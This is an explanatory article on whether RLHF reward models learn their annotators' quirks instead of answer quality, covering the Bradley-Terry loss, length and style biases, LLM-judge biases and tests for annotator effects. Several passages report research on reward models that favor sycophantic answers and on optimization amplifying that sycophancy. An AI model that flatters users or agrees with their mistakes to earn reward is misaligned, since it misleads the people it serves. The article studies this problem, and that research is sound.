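# Do reward models learn the annotator or the task?

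## What can a reward model learn besides the task?

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for better answers. Developers of language models use it in place of a human judge because reinforcement learning requires scores for far more answers than people could read. They collect human judgments on a smaller set of answers, fit a reward model to those judgments, and use it to score the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

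The judgments usually come as preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking which one the annotator, a person or another model, preferred. The label records the choice but not the reason for it. An annotator who picks the longer answer may have picked it because it covers more, or because its length suggests more effort. A reward model that predicts its annotators' choices well may therefore have learned what makes an answer good, what these particular annotators like, or, most likely, some of both.

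### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. They then ranked answers that the team's models had produced, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

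The labels had a large effect. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

An annotation source is the annotator or pool of annotators behind a dataset, such as a group of forty contractors. Sources today are mostly crowds of paid workers, panels of experts, or a single LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to compare or grade answers. In the public dataset MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts annotated each of the 10,461 comparisons. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, takes its scores from GPT-4.

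Each annotation source has quirks, which are stable preferences of its own that aren't part of the task. The task signal is the part of a label that reflects how well an answer does what the prompt asked. Written instructions don't reliably remove quirks. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to labels from Google's Gemma, which had a written constitution to guide its choices. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

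### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers normally build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The pretrained model, called the base model, may already have leanings before it is trained on any labels.

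The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

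Training then minimizes, over all pairs in the dataset, the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

The loss penalizes the reward model for giving a low probability to the annotator's choice. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down.

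This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), in its account of RLHF, derives that the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the win rates in the labels. If 70 out of 100 annotators chose A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 higher than B, which gives a predicted probability of 0.70. The formula has no term for quality, so the model is trained to match the win rate regardless of why the annotators preferred A.

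### Task signal, quirk and noise

Log-odds make it easy to see what goes into a win rate. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the squashing function and gives back the score gap. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write an annotator's choice on this scale as a sum:

log-odds that annotator k prefers A = [quality of A − quality of B] + taste of k × [feature of A − feature of B].

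The first bracket is the task signal. The second term is the annotator's quirk, which is how much they like some feature, such as length, multiplied by how much more of it A has. The choice is also noisy because the result is only a probability, so the same annotator might choose differently tomorrow.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1.0, and B is 200 words longer. An LLM judge adds 0.6 to an answer's score for every 100 words, while a crowd adds 0.2. The judge therefore scores B higher by 0.2, and the crowd scores A higher by 0.6.

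| Who labels the pair | Taste per 100 words | Log-odds for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with no taste for length | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Crowd | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge | 0.6 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Half crowd, half LLM judge | (0.40 implied) | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The LLM judge's taste is strong enough to reverse the order, so a reward model trained only on its labels would score the worse answer higher. The crowd's labels give the right order but understate the gap. Mixing the two sources equally gives a win rate of 0.55, and a reward model fitted to that rate learns a gap of about 0.19, which matches neither source. A single annotator with a taste of 0.40 per 100 words would produce the same result, but the pool contains no such annotator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many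 evaluators produces a score that depends on who was sampled and how, not a neutral human preference.

The example starts from a known quality gap, but real datasets contain only the annotators' choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that these choices cannot separate an answer's quality from a taste that every annotator shares. If that taste is subtracted from the annotators and added to the quality of every answer with the feature, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. The labels therefore fit equally well whether every annotator overrates long answers or long answers really are better.

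In MultiPref, when one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the judgments, or 0.99 in log-odds. Some of this preference is justified, since longer answers are sometimes more complete. Ferrara and colleagues fitted a shared length taste together with the rest of the model and estimated it at between 0.61 and 0.81, depending on the language model and the variant of the method. The split between the length taste and the rest of the model depends on where training started, and they state that choosing the zero point is a normative decision. Labels from annotators known not to have the taste would determine the split, but Ferrara and colleagues leave that experiment for later.

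Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Two judges who both pick the longer answer may share a preference for length. *JABER* (2026), a method for quality control of annotations, starts from the concern that agreement between judges can be the same bias counted twice.

Random noise, by contrast, shrinks as labels accumulate. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that a rater's passing moods average out if they are independent and center on a stable preference. But if a whole workforce labels under lasting strain, the labels shift in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet.

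*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much labeling errors vary between annotators compared with other sources of variation. It uses a related kind of label, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 items. When the consensus label was treated as the truth, errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), less between annotators (0.30), and least between labeling rounds (0.22). When a label counted as an error only if its own annotator later rejected it, variation between items fell to 0.05 and variation between annotators rose to 1.19. These items are not preference pairs, so the numbers don't carry over, but the change is a warning that any figure for an "annotator effect" depends on what the researcher took to be the right answer. Annotators can also disagree without anyone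 making an error. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates slips, such as a misread instruction, from legitimate differences in how people weigh, say, accuracy against brevity.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"The reward model has learned its annotators" can have a weak or a strong meaning. The weak one is that the model has learned its annotators' average preferences. In the example, it rewards length because its labels favored longer responses. The strong one is that the model infers who labeled a given pair and adjusts its prediction, giving a large length bonus on pairs labeled by the LLM judge and a small one on pairs labeled by the crowd.

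The weak claim needs no special mechanism. A reward model can learn a shared taste for length because both that taste and the reward are functions of the text. The strong claim faces an obstacle, because an ordinary reward model receives a prompt and an answer but not the annotator's identity. Ferrara and colleagues give a short proof that no function of prompt and answer alone can express the part of a taste on which annotators differ, since that part depends on who is choosing.

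The researchers simulated 60 annotators in three classes and had them vote on answers signed with different first names. Two classes favored names that the researchers coded as black, and the third leaned slightly the other way. The researchers then trained a small language model on the votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and treats the policy's probabilities as an implicit reward. On new pairs that differed in this attribute, the implicit reward predicted the votes of the class that most favored those names 77% of the time and those of the third class 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers added annotator identities and a taste parameter for each annotator, the figures rose to 86% and 69%.

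That experiment, however, assigned annotators to pairs at random, so the reward model could not identify them from the text. Many real datasets don't assign annotators at random. Suppose the LLM judge labeled all the programming prompts and the crowd labeled all the travel prompts. A reward model could then fit both sources perfectly by learning a bonus of 0.6 per 100 words for code and 0.2 for travel. It would need to represent only the subject, not the annotator. The result would look the same as if length really mattered more in programming.

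So the strong claim needs cues in the prompt or the answers. A prompt plausibly provides such cues when the person who wrote it also chooses between the answers, an arrangement that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the prompt contains a misconception, the annotator probably shares it and may favor the answer that agrees, so the prompt carries information about the annotator's beliefs. Shapira et al. conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labeling does.

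The strong claim is hard to check with public data. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or one merged label, so they don't show the individual differences a test would need.

### The one who chooses and the one who writes

Annotators in a preference dataset choose between answers usually written by someone else. Older work on annotator bias often studied annotators who wrote the examples themselves, as in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). An annotator who writes an example leaves vocabulary and habits of phrasing throughout the text, while one who chooses between two answers records only one bit per pair.

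A reward model can learn to favor an author's style without learning anything about the annotator's tastes. Imagine a dataset that pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one. The strong model's answers usually win on merit, so the phrases it often uses come to predict winning. The reward model may then reward those phrases wherever they appear, which is a defect even though the annotator had no particular liking for them.

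In practice, the roles of writer and chooser overlap. InstructGPT's contractors chose between answers and had also written demonstrations and some of the prompts, so their habits could reach the final model by more than one route. The overlap can be closer with LLM judges, since a judge may be comparing its own answers, or a related model's, with answers from another source. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own or a related model's answers more than their quality warrants. In that case the judge prefers the writer's style, and a reward model that rewards the style has learned a quirk of the judge.

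### From labels to reward model, from reward model to policy

A quirk has two steps to travel before it reaches a chatbot's users, and it can stall at either.

The first step, from the labels to the reward model, depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If both answers in every pair had the same length, even a strong preference about length would leave no trace, because the feature difference in the sum would always be zero. Shapira and colleagues make the same observation about sycophancy: only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer.

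The second step, training the policy against the reward model, can amplify a slight preference in the labels. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β represents how hard the developer optimizes. If the policy in the example starts out giving A and B equal probability and β is 5, it ends up choosing A 95% of the time with the crowd's reward model, 72% with the mixed pool's, and 27% with the LLM judge's. The judge itself chose A 45% of the time.

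Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior becomes more common only if it correlates with high reward (more exactly, with e^(βr)) among the answers the policy already produces. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the size of the change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is how often the policy showed the behavior beforehand, so flattery does not increase in a policy that never flattered.

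They tested the second step on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers per prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence about how optimization affects sycophancy, but it doesn't show why the reward models favored agreement on some prompts, because they were already trained when the experiment began.

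A reward model can also learn a preference that barely affects the chatbot's answers, as apparently happened in the MultiPref experiments of Ferrara and colleagues. Annotators there favored longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, at 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. After DPO, the small model's answers were 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the share with Markdown rose by only 0.035, which is within the variation between training runs. The implicit reward was nevertheless 6.6 percentage points better at predicting the annotators' choices on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't. Someone who inspected only the chatbot's answers would have missed this apparent preference for Markdown in the reward.

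## How can one tell whether a model has learned its annotators?

In 2019, Geva and colleagues raised this question about datasets for testing language understanding. Builders of these datasets often hired a small group of good crowd workers and had each write hundreds of examples. If the same workers wrote both the training and test examples, a model could score well by learning the workers' habits, and no one could tell this from its test score.

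The researchers chose three datasets that record who wrote each example. For OpenBookQA, each worker received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, workers wrote questions that connected two everyday concepts. For MNLI, a worker read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. The five most productive workers in each dataset wrote 53% of OpenBookQA's 5,457 examples, 70% of CommonsenseQA's 11,096, and 22% of MNLI's 402,517.

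### Four tests from 2019

All the tests used BERT, a small pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned anew each time.

In the identity test, Geva and colleagues put the annotator's worker ID in front of every example and compared BERT's accuracy with and without the IDs. If the IDs improve accuracy, an annotator's identity helps predict the right answer, and a model that can infer the annotator from the text could use that to improve its accuracy.

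The recognition test checks whether a model can tell from an example's text who wrote it. BERT had to assign each example to one of the five most productive workers or to "other". The researchers measured its performance with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of a worker's examples and is usually right when it attributes an example to that worker.

The disjoint-annotator test compared BERT's performance on one worker's examples, all held out of training, with its performance on a random split of the same size. The test covered each of the top five workers, as well as five sets of five workers who had written few examples.

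A low score on a new worker's examples is ambiguous, because that worker may simply write hard questions. Scores can also be higher on a new worker, as when BERT did 8 points better on one of OpenBookQA's top workers than on the random split. To control for differences in difficulty, Geva and colleagues moved 10, 20 or 30% of the held-out worker's examples into the training set, removed other examples to keep its size constant, and tested BERT on the rest of that worker's examples.

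| Test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: accuracy without IDs → with IDs | 52.2% → 56.4% | 53.6% → 55.3% | 82.9% → 84.5% |
| Recognition: F1 for the most productive workers | 0.8 (top worker) | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Disjoint annotators: change on five sets of new workers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| Top-up: gain on the held-out worker's other examples | 10 to 20 points | 10 to 20 points | almost none |

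OpenBookQA is the clearest case, since accuracy fell on all five sets of new workers. The sets were small, with the 23-point drop coming from about 44 questions, and repeated runs varied by several points. The consistent direction is therefore stronger evidence than the size of any one drop. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell on some sets and rose on others.

The top-up test rules out difficulty as the whole explanation. If a held-out worker's questions were simply hard, training on a few of them would not have raised the score on the rest by 10 to 20 points. Extra data can't explain the gain either, because the training set stayed the same size. But the test doesn't separate a worker's phrasing from a worker's subjects. If someone wrote thirty questions about magnets, moving some of them into training could produce the same gain. Geva and colleagues attribute the gain to the workers'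 language. They suggest that MNLI doesn't show the problem because it is large and more people wrote it.

The MNLI results also show why no single test is enough. Worker IDs raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance in a dataset of that size. (The similar gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance, with p at about 0.12.) But BERT was poor at recognizing MNLI's workers from their text, so a model without the IDs could make little use of the information they provide.

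### The same tests for a reward model

Unlike these workers, preference annotators mostly choose between texts instead of writing them, so the 2019 numbers don't show how much a reward model learns from its annotators. The tests can still be adapted, though the results of some would then mean something different.

For the identity test, a developer adds the annotator's ID to the reward model's input and checks whether it predicts new choices better. In ordinary classification an ID can help just because some annotators use one label more than others do. In a reward model that kind of help cancels, since only the difference between two scores matters. The ID can only help by changing how much some feature of the answer counts, such as its length. The gain therefore measures how much annotators differ. If all of them like long answers equally, the gain is zero, even though the reward model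 has learned their taste in full. (A later section covers reward models that receive the annotator's identity.)

An identity test can also fail because of its method, even when annotators differ a great deal. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used datasets in which people labeled texts written by others. On a sentiment dataset, BERT reached 47.1% accuracy from the text alone. When the researchers put the annotator's ID in front of the text, much as Geva and colleagues had done, accuracy fell to 39.2%. When they instead gave the model trainable vectors representing each annotator and that annotator's past labels, accuracy rose to 64.6%.

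The recognition test has two counterparts. The first, which is close to what Geva and colleagues did, checks whether the prompt and the two answers are enough to predict who will label the pair. It bears on the strong claim from the previous section, that a reward model infers the annotator and adjusts its prediction, because the reward model sees only that text. The second also uses the annotator's choice and checks whether annotators choose differently enough to be told apart. A reward model can't use the choice to identify the annotator, because the choice is what it has to predict. The strong claim requires both that the text help identify the annotator, which is impossible if pairs are assigned at random, and that annotators choose differently.

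In the disjoint-annotator test, the reward model trains on some annotators' choices and predicts those of others. The developer has to separate prompts as well as people. InstructGPT's labelers, for instance, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same prompt were so closely related that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. If related pairs fall on both sides of the split, the model may score well on new annotators because it saw the same answers in training.

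The top-up test would move some of the new annotators' pairs into training. An ordinary reward model isn't given annotator IDs, so its accuracy on the new annotators' remaining pairs can rise either because their prompts and answers are distinctive or because their labels shift the average preference of the pool.

### New annotators who only label

Ouyang and colleagues ran a disjoint-annotator test on InstructGPT's reward model in 2022. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. The reward models predicted the choices of new labelers with 69.6% accuracy and those of labelers from the training groups with 72.4%. One group of unusually erratic labelers can't explain this small gap, because every group was used for both training and testing. For comparison, training labelers agreed with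 each other 72.6% of the time.

So this reward model had learned little that was specific to individual labelers, though it may still have learned a good deal that was specific to the workforce as a whole. All of the labelers had passed the same screening test, worked from the same instructions and could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. If an answer in that chat room had led all of them, including the new labelers, to favor cautious wording, the model's learned preference for such wording would have counted as success on the test.

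The team also hired separate labelers without screening them, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes could agree on a difference that large.

Outside reward modeling, Deng and colleagues compared known and new annotators on five datasets, each with 82 to 1,481 annotators. They trained BERT on text alone, first with the same annotators in training and test, then with 30% of the annotators held out. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points on hate speech, emotion, humor and language inference, but fell from 47.1% to 43.9% on sentiment. None of the five datasets showed a drop as large as OpenBookQA's 12 to 23 points, which fits the idea that OpenBookQA's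 drops came from the workers' writing. But the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and most of these annotator pools are much larger.

A model given only the text learns the pool's average taste, which new annotators from the same pool tend to share. On the sentiment dataset, a model that also learned individual tastes, through a vector for each annotator, was 64.6% accurate on known annotators but 37.9% accurate on new ones, which is worse than with the text alone. The disjoint-annotator test therefore detects individual tastes well, but a taste common to the whole pool can be detected only with labels from a different annotation source, which a later section discusses.

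Groups of similar people lie between the individual annotator and the whole pool. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) predicted individual people's ratings of safety, offensiveness, politeness, toxicity and doctors' communication with patients. All the test texts were new, but many of the annotators had also appeared in training. This overlap ranged from 40% for toxicity to 92% for offensiveness, so toxicity is the closest to a test on new people. On toxicity, a model that used annotators' age, race, gender and other details had a lower error than every model it was compared with, in every demographic group. It lost this advantage on safety, where demographics hardly predicted the ratings. These results suggest that some tastes belong to groups and carry over to new members, but they aren't conclusive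 because the errors are averaged over familiar and new annotators.

### Can choices alone reveal who chose?

A slight difference in taste between annotators is hard to detect from one label but becomes obvious over a few dozen. In the previous section's worked example, the crowd chose answer A with probability 0.65, and the LLM judge chose it with probability 0.45. Suppose someone sees a single choice that is equally likely to have come from either. The best guess is "crowd" for A and "judge" for B, which is right 60% of the time. With 16 independent choices from the same source on pairs like this one, the best guess is right 79% of the time, and with 50 choices it is right about 93% of the time.

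Real judgments show a similar rise. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that separates LLM judgments from human ones using only the scores and the scored texts. It combines the scores with simple measurements of the text, such as length, readability and hedging words, and with a small language model's ratings of style and format. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between two answers, the detector's F1 rose from 63.9 with a single judgment to 85.0 with 16 judgments from the same source (out of 100, where guessing gives about 50).

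HelpSteer3's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, on a scale from −3 to 3. When Li and colleagues merged the degrees, leaving little more than the direction of the preference, F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7. The standard reward-model loss uses only the direction, so it discards much of the information that distinguished LLM judges from people.

The detector works better when each judgment includes more scores. On HelpSteer2, where each answer receives several ratings, its F1 was above 99. On reviews from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, its F1 was 97.2 with all five of a reviewer's scores and 72.3 with only one.

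The detector's success is partly evidence that the LLM judges have quirks. Detection got worse when Li and colleagues removed the measurements of the text and left only the scores, so the way scores varied with properties like length and style helped identify the judges. A standard text classifier given the same texts and scores did no better than guessing on HelpSteer3, so one classifier's failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that annotators are alike.

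LLM judges don't all have the same signature. Mixing the judgments of several models lowered the detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 from 99.8 to as low as 66.9. The models that people rate most highly as chatbots were the hardest to tell from human judges. They may have fewer quirks than weaker models, or they may share people's quirks, and a detector can't tell which.

LLM judges can also be identified from their scores. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) collected 3,240 evaluations from nine LLM judges, which barely agreed with each other but were each self-consistent. A classifier given only the scores identified the right judge 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

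A judge's scores could be recognizable simply because that judge is stricter than the others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could be identified without using scores or the models' own writing. Ten models were given the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and each picked the 20 most useful ones for a story, 30 times over. A classifier then guessed which model had made each selection by looking up the five most similar of the other 299 selections. It was right 50.7% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%.

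Accuracy varied widely between models around that average. The classifier correctly attributed all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only 3 of Mistral Large 3's 30. GPT-5.5 repeatedly chose the same ingredients, while Mistral's selections overlapped with each other barely more than random ones would. The classifier can recognize an annotator only if its choices are consistent. Choosing 20 items from 200 can also reveal up to 90 bits of information about the annotator, compared with at most one bit for a preference label that picks between two answers.

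### Telling people apart

Human annotators show the same dependence on repetition. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had all judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment in writing. Explanations of the same item resemble each other whoever writes them, so the researchers turned each label and explanation into a vector, did the same for the item, and subtracted the part of the first vector that pointed in the direction of the second. The remainder reflected the annotator more and the item less.

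A classifier identified the right person from one such vector 57.3% of the time, where chance is 25%. When the researchers averaged 50 vectors from the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%, because averaging canceled out the remaining traces of individual items but kept the person's habits. However, these annotators also wrote explanations, so the result reflects both their choices and their writing, and doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be with choices alone.

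*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses data closer to what reward models train on. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they were allowed to answer "neutral". The researchers then prompted a language model with up to eight of one person's past judgments and had it predict that person's other judgments. Its predictions were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those the same model made without examples. The largest gains came when the examples included the person's spoken reasons, so choices alone were again less informative than choices with an explanation.

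How often a person answered "neutral" was the trait that stayed most stable between tasks, with a correlation of 0.73 between helpfulness and harmlessness. Only ten people did both tasks, so the correlation is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9). If it holds up, answering "neutral" is a habit that most reward models could never learn, because the usual loss requires every comparison to have a winner and a loser.

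### What recognition proves

If several annotators label the same pairs and a classifier can identify the annotator from their labels much more often than chance, the labels depend on who gave them. A reward model can't learn differences between annotators without this dependence, but the dependence can exist without the reward model learning any annotator's quirks.

Some recognizable differences between annotators are differences in skill. If one annotator checks every fact and picks the better answer 90% of the time, while another skims and picks it 60% of the time, a classifier given the better answers will soon tell them apart, even if neither annotator has preferences unrelated to the task.

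Other differences disappear before training starts. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than other judges do is easy to recognize from its scores, but this difference is lost when a developer turns the scores into preference pairs.

Labels can reflect annotators' quirks even when a model cannot recognize who produced them. For example, two LLM judges that both prefer longer responses to the same degree and agree on everything else are impossible to tell apart.

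A model may also show a recognizable habit in only one kind of task. Chae and colleagues had their ten models score all 300 selections, and hid the source of each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. This advantage shrank to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Each model had its own habits in choosing ingredients, but the models in general showed no sign of favoring those habits when they judged.

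To tell whether a model has taken on an annotator's habits, one has to test the model itself. Chen and colleagues did this with a small language model, though not with a reward model. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four annotators' labels and explanations, then had the copies label and explain new items. A classifier trained to recognize the four people from groups of their own annotations gave the intended person an average probability of 0.85, up from 0.24, about chance, before fine-tuning. When another language model tried to match single outputs to the right person, it succeeded only 30% of the time, so the resemblance was again clear only across many outputs. To run the same check on reward models, a researcher would train one on each source's labels, have each model choose between new answers, and test whether a classifier trained on the sources' own choices attributes each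 model's choices to the right source.

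## What does a reward model take from a single LLM judge?

In many preference datasets, a single LLM judge labels every pair. A reward model trained on such a dataset learns from that judge alone, and nothing in the data separates the judge's tastes from the task. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), the standard example, GPT-4 rated answers from various language models. It gave each answer an overall score separately, and it also scored four answers to the same prompt side by side on finer criteria. *UltraFeedback* suggests that the side-by-side ratings are less random because GPT-4 can compare the answers and apply one standard to all of them.

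The builders then trained a reward model on these ratings alone, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Averaged over four benchmarks of human preferences, it picked the same answer as people 66.8% of the time, over 6 points more than the open reward models they compared it with. So GPT-4's labels contain plenty of information about the task. The disagreements in the remaining third of cases include the effects of GPT-4's quirks, the reward model's mistakes and differences among people, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate them.

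### Why more labels don't help

In the worked example from the first section, an LLM judge chose the better answer, A, with probability 0.45. With 100 independent labels from this judge on pairs of this kind, A's share of the votes typically lands within 5 points of 45%, so it's hard to tell which answer the judge chooses more often. Collecting 10,000 labels narrows that range to half a point but doesn't correct the judge's error, so a reward model trained on them will almost certainly learn to score the worse answer higher.

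More generally, suppose that annotators' tastes for length vary around the average of some wider population with a standard deviation of τ, and that K of these annotators supply n labels in total. The average taste in the labels then misses the population's average with a variance of about

τ²/K + s²/n,

where s² is the random noise in a single label. More labels shrink only the second term. If τ is 0.3 per 100 words, the first term alone makes a pool of forty annotators miss by about 0.05. It makes a single judge miss by about 0.3, whether the judge labels a thousand pairs or a million.

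Asking the judge again doesn't help much either. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent seven LLM judges the same prompts twice in October 2026. The five judges released in 2026 repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on pairs from preference datasets.

A second model's errors may not be independent of the first's. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of these models and of the 2026 LLM judges on largely the same prompts, and the prompt effects for the two groups correlated at 0.95. Either the models share weaknesses, or some of the rewritten answers differed from the originals in more than the intended cue. The researchers point out that finding out which is true would require human judgments of the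 same answers.

A reward model can still outperform the LLM judges it learns from, because training on many similar pairs can average out their random errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model that averaged 88.6 across several benchmarks, while the ensemble of LLM judges used in its annotation process averaged 86.0. The ensemble scored higher on two benchmarks, including one for correctness, and fell behind mostly on subjective tasks. Because this reward model learned from several judges and people guided the selection of its training data, the result doesn't show that a reward model can avoid the consistent errors of a single judge.

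### The same biases in judges and reward models

Researchers need to measure a judge's preferences before they can tell which ones a reward model could have copied. One way is to add an irrelevant feature to the worse of two answers and count how often the judge changes its verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models.

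They sampled 500 pairs for each bias from the human preferences in the HelpSteer3 dataset. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained the feature, such as a confident tone, and the better one lost it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the new pairs, and the researchers dropped those where it no longer agreed with the original human label. They measured the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. Three of the biases involve the order of the answers or the text around them, so they don't apply to a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

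The overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging. For the reward models, it ranged from 11.4% to 26.6% on the nine biases that apply to them. Three of the reward models are useful to compare because two share training data and two share a base model.

| Correct verdicts overturned by | Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | Older Skywork-Reward on Llama 3.1 8B |
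|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.2% | 20.4% | 46.8% |
| Confident tone | 7.0% | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| Agreement with the user | 10.5% | 13.7% | 13.6% |
| Emotional tone | 6.5% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| Concrete detail | 7.8% | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| All nine biases | 11.4% | 11.4% | 20.6% |

The two V2 models have almost the same profile despite their different base models, while the two Llama models differ on every row but one. For these biases, the training data seems to matter more than the base model. But the newer data differ from the old in size, curation and labeler, and Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to scale and cleaning, so the comparison can't show that either reward model took its biases from a judge.

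The measure also makes the more robust models look worse than they are, because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. Many of its changes were probably reactions to incidental details of the rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 48%, so the features almost certainly swayed it.

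A similar doubt applies to the tests of gender and race, in which Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am black" in front of the better answer. In the race test, this overturned 18 to 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts. They read the result as evidence of discriminatory associations, but any stray personal statement is an odd way to open an answer, and they didn't test a neutral one. Lukassen and colleagues did test a neutral note, "software engineer", and it changed about as many of the typed decision models' verdicts as notes that named disadvantaged groups. Reward models may behave differently, but without that control the race figure can't be read as a measure of racial bias.

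### Judges' tastes change

The choice of judge also matters because judges of different generations have different preferences. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many verdicts a cue changes beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent again. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for any of the five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges penalized padding so heavily that they often stopped preferring a better answer once it was padded. The effects of emotional tone and invented citations were no weaker in the newer judges.

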